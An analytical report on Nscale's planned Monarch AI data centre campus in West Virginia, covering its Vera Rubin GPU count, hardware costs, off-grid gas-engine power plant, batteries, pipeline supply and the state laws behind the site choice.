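Like most neoclouds, Nscale rents space in other companies' data centres. In December 2025 it agreed to rent 40 megawatts from the data centre company WhiteFiber for ten years for about $865 million in total, according to Stock Analysis. That is about $2.2 million per megawatt a year. If Nscale owns the building and the power plant, it doesn't pay rent but has to finance both.

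Cheaper electricity is only a small part of the benefit. The Anthropic contract at Monarch brings in about $16 million per megawatt a year. A megawatt of computing, with a fifth added for cooling and losses, uses about 10,500 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $0.5 million, or 3% of the revenue. Halving its power costs would therefore raise Nscale's profit margin by less than two percentage points.

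Speed matters far more. At Anthropic's rate, delaying a gigawatt of computing by a month postpones about $1.3 billion of revenue, while the chips lose value. A company with its own plant does not have to wait for a utility to build power lines or approve a connection. Data Center Frontier calls Nscale's strategy "power-first" and says AIPCorp's main attraction is avoiding the limits of the utilities.

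In return, Nscale takes on risks that a utility would normally carry. One is a rise in gas prices. An increase of $1 per million British thermal units would add roughly $120 million a year to the cost of fuel for 1.35 gigawatts of computing, assuming typical engine efficiency. Nscale could absorb that, or pass it on if its contracts allow. A long interruption to the gas supply would be much worse, because Monarch would have no grid connection as backup.

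Construction is probably the larger risk. Nscale has to finish a power plant and a data centre at about the same time, and a delay to either one would leave the other idle. Neither Nscale nor Fidelis had built anything like Monarch before. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) lists specialists in real estate, construction and federal energy regulation on the firm's team, which suggests how far the purchase took Nscale beyond its usual business.

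Owning the plant also ties Nscale more closely to one place, whereas a neocloud that rents can leave when its lease ends. Monarch's plant would supply only customers in its own district, so if demand for AI computing fell, Nscale could be left with gas engines and no buyers for their power. A utility that loses a large customer can sell the power to others on its grid.

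## What would 1.35 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems consist of?

At full size, the first phase of Monarch would hold about 430,000 Rubin GPUs in roughly 6,000 racks, spread over three very large buildings. Nscale would buy the computers as complete racks.

### From chip to rack

A Vera Rubin rack contains Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs (central processors), which run ordinary software, such as the programs that prepare data for the GPUs. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion calculations a second, for running trained models. This is a best case, because it uses four-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's rating for training new models is 35 petaflops, which assumes no skipping.

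Memory often limits a GPU more than arithmetic does. To generate each piece of text, the GPUs running a language model have to read a large part of its parameters (the numbers learned in training). A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 19.2 terabytes a second, so it could read its entire memory about 67 times a second. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so it needs at least two GPUs. Operators usually spread such models over many more to answer users quickly.

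NVIDIA mounts two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU on a board it calls a superchip. Each tray holds two superchips, and the rack's 18 trays hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total. The trays have no internal cables, fans or hoses, which NVIDIA says cuts the time to assemble each one from hours to a minute. Monarch would need about 107,000 trays.

The GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own network, at 3 terabytes a second each, which lets software treat the 72 GPUs almost as one very large processor. This matters most for "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks that may sit on different GPUs. NVIDIA's current specification page lists a total of 216 terabytes a second per rack, but the company was still giving 260 in July 2026, so it seems to have lowered the specification since then.

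NVLink runs over copper inside the rack. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood notes that an NVL72 rack contains about 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles. Copper is cheap and reliable, but at NVLink speeds it works only over a few metres, so NVIDIA has to pack the GPUs close together.

### Cooling and the network between racks

A rack at full power gives off about as much heat as 150 electric room heaters. Air cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so Vera Rubin racks are entirely liquid-cooled. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a second loop of water, which carries it through the building to equipment outdoors.

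The coolant can enter the rack at 45°C, and summer afternoons in Point Pleasant usually reach about 30°C. Since water loses heat to the outside air only when it is warmer than the air, coolant this warm could be cooled mostly by simple outdoor radiators, known as dry coolers. These use far less electricity than chillers, which work like large refrigerators.

NVIDIA writes in its technical guidance that chillers remain important in hot weather and as a backup, although it has described this design as "chiller-free". Some supporting equipment still needs cold air. According to measuredai, Monarch's buildings would have chilled-water plants and dry coolers, in closed loops that need little fresh water.

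Data travels between racks over a separate, slower network that gives each GPU about 0.45 terabytes a second, less than a sixth of its NVLink speed. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. NVIDIA sells two kinds of equipment for this network, Spectrum-X Ethernet and Quantum-X800 InfiniBand. Nscale has not named its choice, but Ethernet is more likely because the reference design Nscale plans to follow includes it.

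NVIDIA's standard building block for large systems is a group of eight racks with 576 GPUs, and Monarch would have nearly 750 such groups. It is unclear whether they would all work as a single machine. NVIDIA says Google's network for Vera Rubin can join tens of thousands of GPUs at one site, and nearly a million across several sites. Serving a trained model to many users does not require a single machine, because each request can go to a different group of racks. The size of the connected cluster matters much more for training a very large model.

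A working campus also needs racks that hold no Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA says the wider Vera Rubin range includes racks for network switches and storage, racks with 256 Vera CPUs each, and racks of Groq chips that help models run faster. Nscale's release mentions only the NVL72.

### Three buildings shaped like an H

The planned layout comes from West Virginia's permit files, which measuredai has examined. Each building's four wings would form an H around a central core containing shared networking, electrical and cooling equipment. Each building would have about 1.7 million square feet (158,000 square metres) of floor space, for a total of about 5 million square feet.

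If Nscale divides the computing equally, the numbers work out as follows.

| Unit | Rubin GPUs | Racks | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 72 | 1 | 226 kW |
| Wing | 35,800 | 500 | 112.5 MW |
| Building | 143,000 | 1,990 | 450 MW |
| First phase of the campus | 430,000 | 5,970 | 1.35 GW |

This leaves about 850 square feet of building per rack, and each rack covers less than ten. The rest would go to aisles, pumps, power equipment, network gear and offices.

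Each wing's 150-megawatt peak is a third more than the 112.5 megawatts for its computers. That allowance is reasonable compared with NVIDIA's example budget for a 100-megawatt site, which sets aside 20 megawatts for cooling and other overheads. Monarch's 12 wings would draw about 1.8 gigawatts. Setting aside the same proportion there would leave 1.44 gigawatts for racks of every kind, enough for the 1.35 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems plus some networking and storage.

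measuredai argues that the H shape keeps every hall close to a shared network core, and it connects this with the short reach of copper. However, copper limits the distances within a rack, and links between wings would run over optical fibre, which easily crosses a building. A compact layout still saves fibre and shortens delays. The more practical benefit is probably that Nscale can repeat the same wing 12 times.

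The one large contract at Monarch that has become public also matches the division into three buildings. Anthropic will reportedly take the first building, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract*, and its 460 megawatts are very close to a third of the 1.35 gigawatts. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft withdrew from its letter of intent in the summer. The figure of 430,000 GPUs therefore describes the size of the first phase, not an order from Microsoft.

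For comparison, the Japanese company Noetra is working with NVIDIA on a national AI site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which NVIDIA was promoting in late 2026 as the world's first national AI infrastructure. That system would fill less than one of Monarch's 12 wings. Monarch would also have nearly nine times as many GPUs as Nscale was running across all its sites in November. Nscale's updated prospectus that month put the number at 50,000, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

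### Where the figure of 430,000 comes from

Nscale's release does not give the number of GPUs. Its headline measures them by power, as "1.35GW of NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs". The earliest source for the 430,000 figure is the notice that Aker filed in Oslo that evening, which qualifies it with "around" and "approximately". The Next Web and others repeated the figure. Aker was in a good position to know, because its chief executive sits on Nscale's board.

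Nscale or Aker probably got the figure of 430,000 GPUs by dividing 1.35 gigawatts by the power draw of a rack, although neither company has published its method. In its planning documents for data centre operators, NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs at its highest power setting. At that draw, 1.35 gigawatts would power 5,947 racks, or about 428,000 GPUs, which rounds to 430,000.

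The calculation also shows that Aker counted each Rubin GPU as one unit, although it contains two large pieces of silicon. NVIDIA once planned to count those pieces separately and call the rack "NVL144". If Aker had counted that way, there would be only about 3,000 racks, and each would draw about 450 kilowatts, twice its rating.

measuredai gives a lower range for the rack, 180 to 220 kilowatts. At those levels, 5,970 racks would draw between 1.07 and 1.31 gigawatts, leaving 40 to 280 megawatts of the 1.35 gigawatts unexplained. measuredai assumes that the 1.35 gigawatts includes cooling and electrical losses, and so arrives at a higher count of 6,000 to 7,500 racks. This is possible, but the planned peak of 1.8 gigawatts already allows 450 megawatts for such things. The simpler explanation is that the lower range reflects more economical power settings, while Nscale planned for the maximum.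 The network and storage racks would then have to draw on the other 450 megawatts, or Nscale would have to install slightly fewer GPUs.

Companies do not all measure a site's power in the same way. Data Center Frontier's figures for Nscale's Texas site work out to 166 kilowatts per rack, well above the 120 to 140 kilowatts that measuredai gives for racks of that generation. The Texas figure probably includes cooling and losses, so comparing the two sites by megawatts alone would make Monarch look smaller than it is.

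The final GPU count could exceed 430,000, because racks rarely draw their maximum power and almost never all do so at once. NVIDIA sells a planning method called MaxLPS, in which software tracks each rack's power use and reassigns unused power to other racks, so the operator can install more racks on the same supply. In one test with the DeepSeek-R1 model, NVIDIA cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without reducing its output. NVIDIA projects that the method could fit up to 40% more GPUs into a site, which at Monarch would mean about 600,000.

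That projection is for running finished models. Training keeps the GPUs busier and leaves less power to share. The operator also has to provide the extra floor space, cooling and network connections before it builds, and Nscale has not announced that it will. Still, 430,000 Rubin chips is probably closer to a minimum than a maximum for 1.35 gigawatts.

### The DSX design and the "flagship" label

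Nscale plans to build Monarch to the "Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory reference design", a set of tested plans that a builder can adapt. According to NVIDIA (2026), the design covers how to combine the computers, Ethernet network and storage, and includes guidance on power, cooling and control systems. It comes with a method for making a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the site that engineers can use to test a layout before building it.

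The design also includes several pieces of software. Max-Q gets as much computing as possible from a fixed power supply, Exchange passes signals between the computers and the building's equipment, and Flex adjusts the computers' power demand to what the grid can supply. Because Monarch would have no grid connection at first, Flex would be useful there mainly for coordinating the computers with the engines.

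Nscale is following DSX, but NVIDIA lets builders use as many or as few of the design's components as they want, and Nscale has not published a list of those it has chosen. The buildings' H shape comes from the site's developer, not from DSX. Tom's Hardware connects DSX with two other sites, a 2-gigawatt site in Georgia that belongs to the data centre company Switch and the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

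Nscale's release calls Monarch a "global flagship deployment" of Vera Rubin, and Nscale a "Global Flagship Deployment Partner". NVIDIA's release of the same day described the site only as one of the largest AI factories in the world. Neither release commits NVIDIA to a number of chips, a place in the delivery queue or a fixed price. The label may still help Nscale a little, because NVIDIA has a stake in the company and would be embarrassed if a project it had promoted stood empty. But NVIDIA also has to satisfy Microsoft, Google and other customers that buy far more.

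On the day of the Monarch announcement, Nscale (2026) wrote that it would be the first provider other than Microsoft to deploy Vera Rubin. But by July, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google and Oracle, and Nebius had received its first system in Finland. Nscale switched on its first rack in November, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Dell supplied the servers, and Nscale did not name the site. The launch came earlier than Nscale had planned, since its March announcement had promised 2027.

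### Shipments so far and the chips that come next

By late 2026, NVIDIA was shipping Vera Rubin in large quantities. The systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, which ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The first computers at Monarch are due about a year after that. By then the early shortage may have eased, and Nscale's place in the queue would matter less. But Nscale has other sites to fill. Before the Anthropic deal became public, it had 194,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in use or under contract, according to The Next Web's August article on the share listing.

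Later tranches could arrive when Rubin is no longer the newest chip. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* reported that NVIDIA's March 2025 roadmap included Rubin Ultra, a larger version. NVIDIA planned it for the second half of 2027, and a new generation, Feynman, for 2028. In November 2026 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in NVIDIA's quarterly results that the roadmap was "on track". Rubin Ultra could therefore be shipping by the time Monarch opens, and Feynman before Nscale has filled the third building.

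CoreWeave measured ten times as much text per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from the previous generation, though NVIDIA helped prepare the system and the test covered only one model. Even a much smaller improvement would give customers good reason to want the newer chips on a campus limited by power, because the same engines could support more output.

Newer chips could be hard to fit into buildings planned for older ones. NVIDIA's open rack design for the Vera Rubin generation supports up to 250 kilowatts (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*). In 2025, NVIDIA planned about 600 kilowatts for a Rubin Ultra rack. At that power, a wing with 112.5 megawatts for computing could run fewer than 190 racks instead of 500, and each rack would need much thicker power lines and stronger cooling. Nscale could avoid some of these problems by finishing the later wings only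 once it knows which racks will go into them.

Nscale's release mentions "future technologies," which allows for such a change but doesn't specify how it would work or limit the later equipment to NVIDIA's products. A final contract would have to establish who chooses the new hardware, who pays if it costs more, and whether the customer is buying a fixed number of gigawatts or a fixed number of GPUs. The number of GPUs will change with each generation if the contract fixes the gigawatts, but Nscale may need more power than it has planned if the contract fixes the GPUs.

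### What the hardware would cost

NVIDIA does not publish rack prices, so any estimate has to start from the cost per gigawatt. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, Monarch's servers would cost $67 billion. That is $11.3 million per rack, or $157,000 per GPU including its share of the CPUs, memory and other parts. measuredai based the per-gigawatt figure on recent NVL72 prices, which may partly reflect the previous generation.

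A Norwegian estimate implies a lower cost. Sævold puts the data centre and its gas plant at 640 billion kroner, or about $70 billion. That total must include the computers, because Nscale puts its investment in the campus and power plant alone at more than $20 billion. Subtracting Nscale's figure leaves at most $50 billion for hardware, or about $8.4 million per rack and $116,000 per GPU.

A reasonable estimate for the computers is therefore $50 billion to $67 billion, at least two and a half times the $20 billion for the land, buildings and power plant. The price could still change before Nscale has to pay. Shilov reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing for the financial year that ends in January 2028. Delivery of Monarch's first tranche is planned for that financial year.

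## How is the campus meant to generate its own electricity?

Nscale plans to generate electricity at Monarch with 864 natural gas engines, each driving its own generator, and to steady their output with batteries. Most of the public detail comes from the air permit application that its subsidiary Monarch Cloud Campus LLC filed with West Virginia's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) on 20 April 2026. The DEP's list of current applications, *NSR Permit Applications*, still included Monarch in late November, so the design could change before the state approves it.

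### Why not wait for the grid?

A grid connection for a campus this size would take new power lines and probably new power plants, because West Virginia has little spare capacity in either. measuredai puts the wait for a connection at four to seven years but does not cite a source. A decision by the state's utility regulator is firmer evidence of a long wait. On 17 November 2026, the regulator allowed two utilities, Mon Power and Potomac Edison, to build a 1,200-megawatt gas plant in Monongalia County for $2.48 billion. They expect to finish it in late 2031, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV PSC Approves $2.48B, 1,200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Mon County* (2026). That is four years after the date Nscale has promised for its first computers, and the plant's output would cover only two thirds of Monarch's demand.

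The shortage extends beyond West Virginia. PJM runs the grid there and in all or part of twelve other states, and its December 2025 auction for future generating capacity fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its target.

Other developers are also putting gas plants next to data centres. In May 2026 the pipeline company Williams committed to a 682-megawatt project in Ohio, its fifth of this kind, S&P Global reported. Monarch's first phase would be three times that size. These projects avoid the wait for a grid connection but can face other delays. In August 2025 the leaders of AltaGas, which owns a gas utility in the Washington area, said that data centre developers and their partners were still trying to get long-distance pipeline capacity and generating equipment, according to S&P Global. PwC's *Adapting domestic gas infrastructure to meet AI's energy demand* describes permits, pipelines, turbines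 and time as often scarcer than money.

Without the grid, Monarch lacks a cheap source of backup power. A grid pools hundreds of power plants, so when one fails the others make up the difference, and each customer pays for only a small share of the spare capacity. Monarch has to own all of its spare capacity, and it can't buy grid power instead when gas is expensive.

Nscale (2026) wrote that the microgrid's design would allow a later connection to the grid for selling surplus power, which state law permits within limits. The same connection could physically carry power in, so it might one day serve as backup. Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*, a profile by a company that tracks energy projects, found no public plan to build such a connection.

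### Why engines and not turbines?

Monarch would use reciprocating engines, in which pistons turn a shaft, as in a car or a ship. Most large gas plants use turbines instead. The most efficient of these are combined-cycle plants, like the one planned in Monongalia County, which will use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine.

Monarch is meant to use engines instead of combined-cycle turbines because the turbines cost much more up front, are hard to get, and adapt less easily to a changing load, according to an article by the consultancy RBN Energy quoted in The Million Dollar Way's *NScale's Monarch LDC In West Virginia* (2026). In 2025, the makers of large turbines already had orders stretching towards the end of the decade, whereas Caterpillar is due to finish delivering Monarch's engines in August 2027.

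Engines also suit a campus that opens in stages. Caterpillar builds them in a factory, and each can start generating once it has fuel, cooling and a connection, while a combined-cycle plant produces little until a very large unit is complete. Spread evenly over the twelve months of deliveries, 864 engines come to 72 a month, which is the number Nscale needs to power one wing of a data centre.

Building this quickly means burning more fuel. An engine plant like Monarch's uses about 8,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, while a modern combined-cycle plant uses roughly 6,500. At a constant 1.8 gigawatts and an assumed gas price of $3 per million Btu, the extra gas costs about $95 million a year. Even a month's delay would postpone far more revenue than that, so waiting for a more efficient plant would not be worthwhile.

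Accounts differ on which engine Caterpillar will supply. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that AIPCorp's January agreement covered 2 gigawatts of G3516 "fast response" generator sets and was a first order for the campus's initial phases. The permit application specifies the G3520K, a larger engine with 20 cylinders instead of 16. Nscale's March release mentioned only the "G3500 series", which includes both. The application is later and more detailed, so the G3520K is the better guess.

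The quantities also differ slightly. At 2.5 megawatts each, 2 gigawatts would take 800 engines, 64 fewer than in the application. Caterpillar may have rounded its figure down, or Nscale may have to order more.

### How the plant fits together

The engines would stand in 12 groups, called power nodes in the application. Each node would have eight halls of nine engines each, 72 in all, and would produce up to 180 megawatts to supply one wing of a data centre. Four nodes would serve each of the three H-shaped buildings. Each engine delivers 3,513 horsepower, more than the largest towboat engines on that part of the Ohio River, according to Ross's *Point Pleasant data center*.

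Together the engines could produce 2.16 gigawatts, while the campus would draw about 1.8 gigawatts at its peak, mostly for the computers. Nscale's project page, *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia*, now lists the first phase's computing capacity as 1.38 gigawatts, slightly more than in March. Anthropic has taken 460 megawatts, exactly a third of that capacity.

The number of engines that could be out of service at peak follows directly:

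1,800 MW ÷ 2.5 MW = 720 engines needed

864 − 720 = 144 engines to spare

One engine in six could therefore be broken down or in for servicing without affecting the computers. The operators could keep the spare engines switched off to reduce wear, or run all 864 at about 83% of full power so that the rest can raise output at once if some fail.

Monarch loses 2.5 megawatts when a single engine fails, so a turbine plant would need more spare capacity for the same protection. Four 450-megawatt turbines could carry the peak load, and a fifth would cover a breakdown, bringing the total to 2.25 gigawatts. Even then, the campus would be 450 megawatts short if one turbine failed while another was being overhauled.

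How well the spare engines protect the campus also depends on whether the nodes can share power. A wing needs up to 150 megawatts, or 60 engines, so its 72-engine node has 12 to spare. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine is out of action 8% of the time, independently of the others. On average, about six of a node's engines would be down. The chance that more than 12 are down at once is about 0.45%, so an isolated node at full load would fall short for roughly 40 hours a year. With 12 such nodes, at least one would be short about 5% of the time.

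If the nodes are linked, the risk almost disappears. On average, about 69 engines would be down across the plant, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 144 would be down at once. The campus could lose a whole node and still have 72 spare engines in the others. Drawings from the permit files, reproduced by measuredai, show each node's power going towards its data centre and the adjacent nodes, so Nscale seems to intend some sharing.

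These odds assume that engines fail independently. A software fault in the control system or a loss of gas pressure could stop hundreds of them at once, and spare engines on the same pipeline would not help if the gas pressure dropped.

### Why the load jumps, and what batteries do about it

A training run divides one calculation among thousands of GPUs. They all compute for a moment, wait while they exchange results, and then start again, so their power use rises and falls together. measuredai describes swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, but doesn't cite a source. If a training run that filled a whole building crashed, demand could drop by several hundred megawatts within about a second.

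Answering users' questions puts less strain on the power supply because millions of requests start and finish at different times, so their peaks largely cancel out.

On any electrical system, generation has to match demand at every moment. When demand jumps, the extra energy at first comes from the rotation of the engines and generators, which slow down. American equipment is designed for alternating current at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz), and this frequency drops as the generators slow. If it moves too far from 60 hertz, protective devices start disconnecting equipment.

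A rough calculation shows how little time Monarch would have. Engine sets are fairly light for their power, so suppose that their moving parts store as much energy as they generate in one second at full output. If demand suddenly rose by 10% of that output, the shortfall would drain a tenth of the stored energy in the first second. Because the energy depends on the square of the speed, the speed would fall by about 5%:

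60 Hz × 0.95 = 57 Hz

A drop to 57 hertz would be an emergency on any American grid. The grid across the eastern United States carries hundreds of gigawatts, so the same jump of about 200 megawatts would barely change the frequency there. An off-grid campus also has to provide this stability itself.

The engines can't react quickly enough alone, because a dangerous drop takes one second. According to RBN, Caterpillar's "fast response" sets go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, while a turbine typically needs several minutes. The seven-second figure is for the smaller G3516. The engines in the permit application are G3520Ks and may be slower, since the summary of Caterpillar's *G3520K 2567 kW* advertises a "shorter time to full load" without giving the number of seconds.

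Batteries cover the gap because their electronics can change output within a fraction of a second. They discharge when demand jumps and recharge when it drops, so the load on the engines is much smoother and the engines can adjust over several seconds. If demand stays higher, the operators start more engines.

The batteries have to deliver a lot of power but need not store much energy for this job. Suppose the engines took seven seconds to rise steadily from nothing to 1.8 gigawatts, with batteries making up the rest:

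½ × 1.8 GW × 7 s = 6.3 GJ, or 1.75 MWh

About thirty electric car batteries hold that much energy. Running the whole campus for ten minutes, long enough to start spare engines or save work in progress, would take 300 megawatt-hours.

Nscale has not published the size of its batteries, and Cleanview lists the capacity as unspecified. In text posted on The Million Dollar Way, RBN expected the system to be one of the largest in the United States, which would mean at least hundreds of megawatts. measuredai reports that battery deliveries were to begin in 2026. The supplier is also unclear, because accounts of the Caterpillar agreement mention batteries without saying whether they are part of the order.

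Nscale could also reduce the swings at their source. NVIDIA put energy storage into the power supplies of its earlier GB300 racks, and lets operators limit how quickly GPUs raise their power use. Ramping up more slowly loses some computing time, but it could allow for smaller batteries.

### What happens if the gas engines stop?

Behind the gas engines and batteries, Monarch would have diesel generators. measuredai lists the following equipment from the permit files.

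| Equipment | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar G3520K gas engines | 864 | Everyday power |
| Caterpillar C175-20 diesel engines | 48 | Emergency power, 16 per building |
| Generac SD-1000 diesel units | 12 | Emergency power |
| Clarke diesel engines | 6 | Pumping water in a fire |
| Gas-fired heaters | 6 | Warming the incoming gas |

These add up to 936, while the press reported 984 gas and diesel engines. Ross breaks the higher number into 864 main engines and 120 others, six of which burn gas and the rest diesel. The six gas-burning units are almost certainly the heaters, which produce no electricity. The two totals differ by 48, which is also the number of large Caterpillar diesels in measuredai's count. Either the campus would have 96 of these and measuredai missed half, or someone counted them twice. Both counts include the 864 engines that would normally power the campus.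 The Information's earlier figure of roughly 1,000 was presumably a rounded estimate.

The diesels could not run the data centres. A C175-20 set produces up to about 4 megawatts and an SD-1000 about 1 megawatt, so all the diesels together would supply around 200 megawatts, or 11% of the peak load. Even 96 large diesels would supply under 400 megawatts. That is enough to keep pumps, controls and some network equipment going while the computers shut down properly, and probably to help restart the gas engines afterwards. By contrast, many data centres on the grid have enough diesel generators to run everything through a power cut.

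The effect of an outage would depend on the customer's work. A training run periodically saves its progress and can resume from the last save, so it loses some hours of work. A company answering users' questions has to send them to another site immediately or reject them.

### Where the gas comes from

Hope Gas, a West Virginia utility with about 140,000 customers, is to build and operate the pipeline that feeds the plant. The Prosperity Line would run 30 miles north from Putnam County to the campus, along the Ohio River, a state highway and a railway. Hope Gas announced it in March 2026 as a $250 million investment and said it would finish the 24-inch pipe by the end of the year.

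The line is unusual for a company that mainly delivers gas to homes and businesses. The company's first such pipeline, near Morgantown, was also about 30 miles long but only 16 inches wide, and cost $177 million, according to Hope Gas' *Expanding Energy Access*.

Besides Monarch, Hope Gas intends to supply a metal alloy producer, projects by Babcock & Wilcox, and new homes and shops in Mason County. All of these except possibly Babcock & Wilcox would need much less gas than the campus. ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction* describes the pipeline's funding as private, but a utility normally recovers such an investment from the customers who use the pipeline. If Hope Gas charged Monarch $30 million a year, or 12% of the pipeline's cost, that would add about 22 cents per million Btu to the price of Monarch's gas at full load.

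The plant's daily use of gas at peak load works out as follows:

1.8 GW × 24 hours = 43.2 million kWh

43.2 million kWh × 8,500 Btu = 367 billion Btu

367 billion Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot ≈ 0.35 billion cubic feet

This falls within measuredai's range of 0.3 to 0.4 billion cubic feet. About two million American homes that have gas burn that much on an average day. Actual use would be somewhat lower, because the computers would rarely all draw their maximum power at once.

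The assumed 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour is higher than the roughly 7,400 Btu implied by Caterpillar's best efficiency of 46% for the engine. Engine makers leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust's water vapour, but gas companies charge for it. Including that heat raises the engine's figure to about 8,200 Btu, and wear and running below full power could account for the remaining difference.

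The Prosperity Line has to connect to a larger pipeline, and neither Nscale nor Hope Gas has publicly named it. measuredai thinks it is most likely Mountaineer XPress, a 36-inch interstate line that passes through both Putnam and Mason counties. It is the only line of its size in both counties, and gas would reach the plant at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a pressure typical of interstate pipelines. (The engines need less than 150. Gas cools sharply as it expands, which is why the plant has heaters.)

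Mountaineer XPress can carry about 2.66 billion cubic feet a day, so Monarch would use 13% of it. But other companies have already reserved about 98% of the capacity, leaving only about 0.05 billion cubic feet a day, a seventh of what Monarch needs. Nscale could get around this by buying from a gas producer that has already reserved space on the line and would deliver in Mason County instead of farther along.

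Being close to the wells does not guarantee supply. In December 2022 a winter storm froze equipment and cut Appalachian gas production by at least a fifth for a few days. Cleanview reports that the campus has access to several pipelines, which would help if one failed, but the Prosperity Line is the only one announced for the plant.

The pipe would provide a short reserve. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, 30 miles of 24-inch pipe holds about 50 million cubic feet of gas, a little over three hours' use at full load. If the supply stopped at the southern end, the engines could probably run for two or three hours on the gas left in the pipe, provided the pipe stayed intact. Nscale could use that time to move customers' work elsewhere.

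### Fuel contracts and price risk

The public announcements do not include the gas supplier, the price or the length of any supply contract. Hope Gas would own the pipe, but another company could sell Nscale the gas. A data centre developer can sign a long fixed-price contract, pay the market price, or combine the two. It can also require its customers, by contract, to pay for fuel.

The table shows what full-load operation would cost at different gas prices, excluding pipeline charges. The last column compares that cost with the roughly $22 billion a year that 1.35 gigawatts would earn at Anthropic's rate.

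| Gas price per million Btu | Fuel per kWh | Fuel per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.7 cents | $270 million | 1.2% |
| $4 | 3.4 cents | $540 million | 2.5% |
| $8 | 6.8 cents | $1.07 billion | 4.9% |

American benchmark gas prices passed $8 in the summer of 2022 and were close to $2 two years later, so the whole range is realistic. Appalachian gas usually sells below the benchmark because producers there have limited pipeline space to send it elsewhere. Monarch would benefit from that discount, though new pipelines and other data centres could shrink it.

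Nscale could afford even the highest price in the table if its computers were busy. The risk is greater if they are underused, because a long contract may oblige Nscale to pay for gas or pipeline space it no longer needs. High gas prices could also coincide with low demand for computing, since the two are independent.

### From 2 gigawatts to 8

Nscale plans to reach about 8 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2031 (8.1 according to RBN Energy), equal to roughly half of West Virginia's current capacity.

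Generating 8 gigawatts with the same engines would take 3,200 of them, 2,336 more than in the first phase. At the pace of the first order, Caterpillar would need two years and eight months to deliver the additional engines. It would finish before the end of 2031 if Nscale ordered in time and the queue had not grown much longer. The January agreement describes the expansion only as a plan.

Gas could be the harder limit. With the same proportion of spare engines, the larger campus would burn about 1.3 billion cubic feet a day at peak, half the capacity of Mountaineer XPress and about a seventh of West Virginia's current gas production. A standard engineering formula suggests that a 24-inch pipe of the Prosperity Line's length and pressure can deliver 0.5 to 0.9 billion cubic feet a day, depending on how much pressure the operator is willing to lose. The line as announced could therefore support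 some growth beyond the first phase, but not 8 gigawatts.

measuredai reports that the pipeline's construction permit would cover both a 24-inch and a 30-inch line. It considers this routine for a system that joins a wide main pipe to a narrower branch. If Hope Gas laid both along the whole route, they might carry enough for the full campus. The gas would still have to come from somewhere, and with Mountaineer XPress almost fully reserved, a pipeline company would probably have to expand it or build another.

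RBN mentions that Nscale could also switch to turbines for the later phases. Turbines ordered now might arrive about when the expansion needs them, and a combined-cycle plant would cut gas use per kilowatt-hour by nearly a quarter. The first phase's engines could then handle quick changes in load while the turbines ran steadily. Either way, Nscale would have to apply for further air permits, because the April application covers only the first 2.16 gigawatts.

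## Why West Virginia, and what does its law allow?

West Virginia has cheap gas, and its government has rewritten state laws to attract data centre developers. The main law is House Bill 2014 of 2025, the Power Generation and Consumption Act. It lets a company generate and sell electricity inside a certified district without being regulated as a utility, and it stops counties and towns from restricting projects there.

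### The state's attractions and drawbacks

Gas is the most obvious attraction, though it explains the choice of region better than the choice of state. West Virginia has plenty, since Monarch's first phase would burn about 4% of the state's production. But Pennsylvania and Ohio produce gas from the same rock formations, and Williams is already building gas-fired power plants for data centres in Ohio.

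The site is unusual for West Virginia. It is farmland beside the Ohio River, with a state highway and a railway running past, so barges and trains can bring in heavy equipment. Most large flat sites in this mountainous state lie along rivers, where flooding is a risk. measuredai found complaints about flooding in the state's spring 2026 inspection records for the site.

The site's distance from the main data centre clusters should not be much of a problem. It is about 90 miles from the cluster in Columbus, Ohio, and about 250 miles from the one in northern Virginia. Light in an optical fibre travels 250 miles and back in about four milliseconds, a delay that users of an AI model would not notice. Nscale may have to pay for new cable to the site, but that would cost little compared with the campus.

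The lack of an existing data centre industry is a more serious drawback. The West Virginia Press Association reported that, nine months after House Bill 2014 passed, data centre development in the state had not accelerated and still trailed Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. Mason County has only about 25,000 people, so Nscale will have to bring in many of its electricians and technicians.

The state government has tried to make up for this with speed and political support. In April 2026 Governor Patrick Morrisey signed another law that aims to more than triple the state's generating capacity, to 50 gigawatts by 2050, according to Aton's *West Virginia embraces the data center boom* (2026). A willing government was more valuable to a developer because several other states were rushing to impose moratoriums on data centres, as News and Sentinel's *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections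 in new data center principles* (2026) noted.

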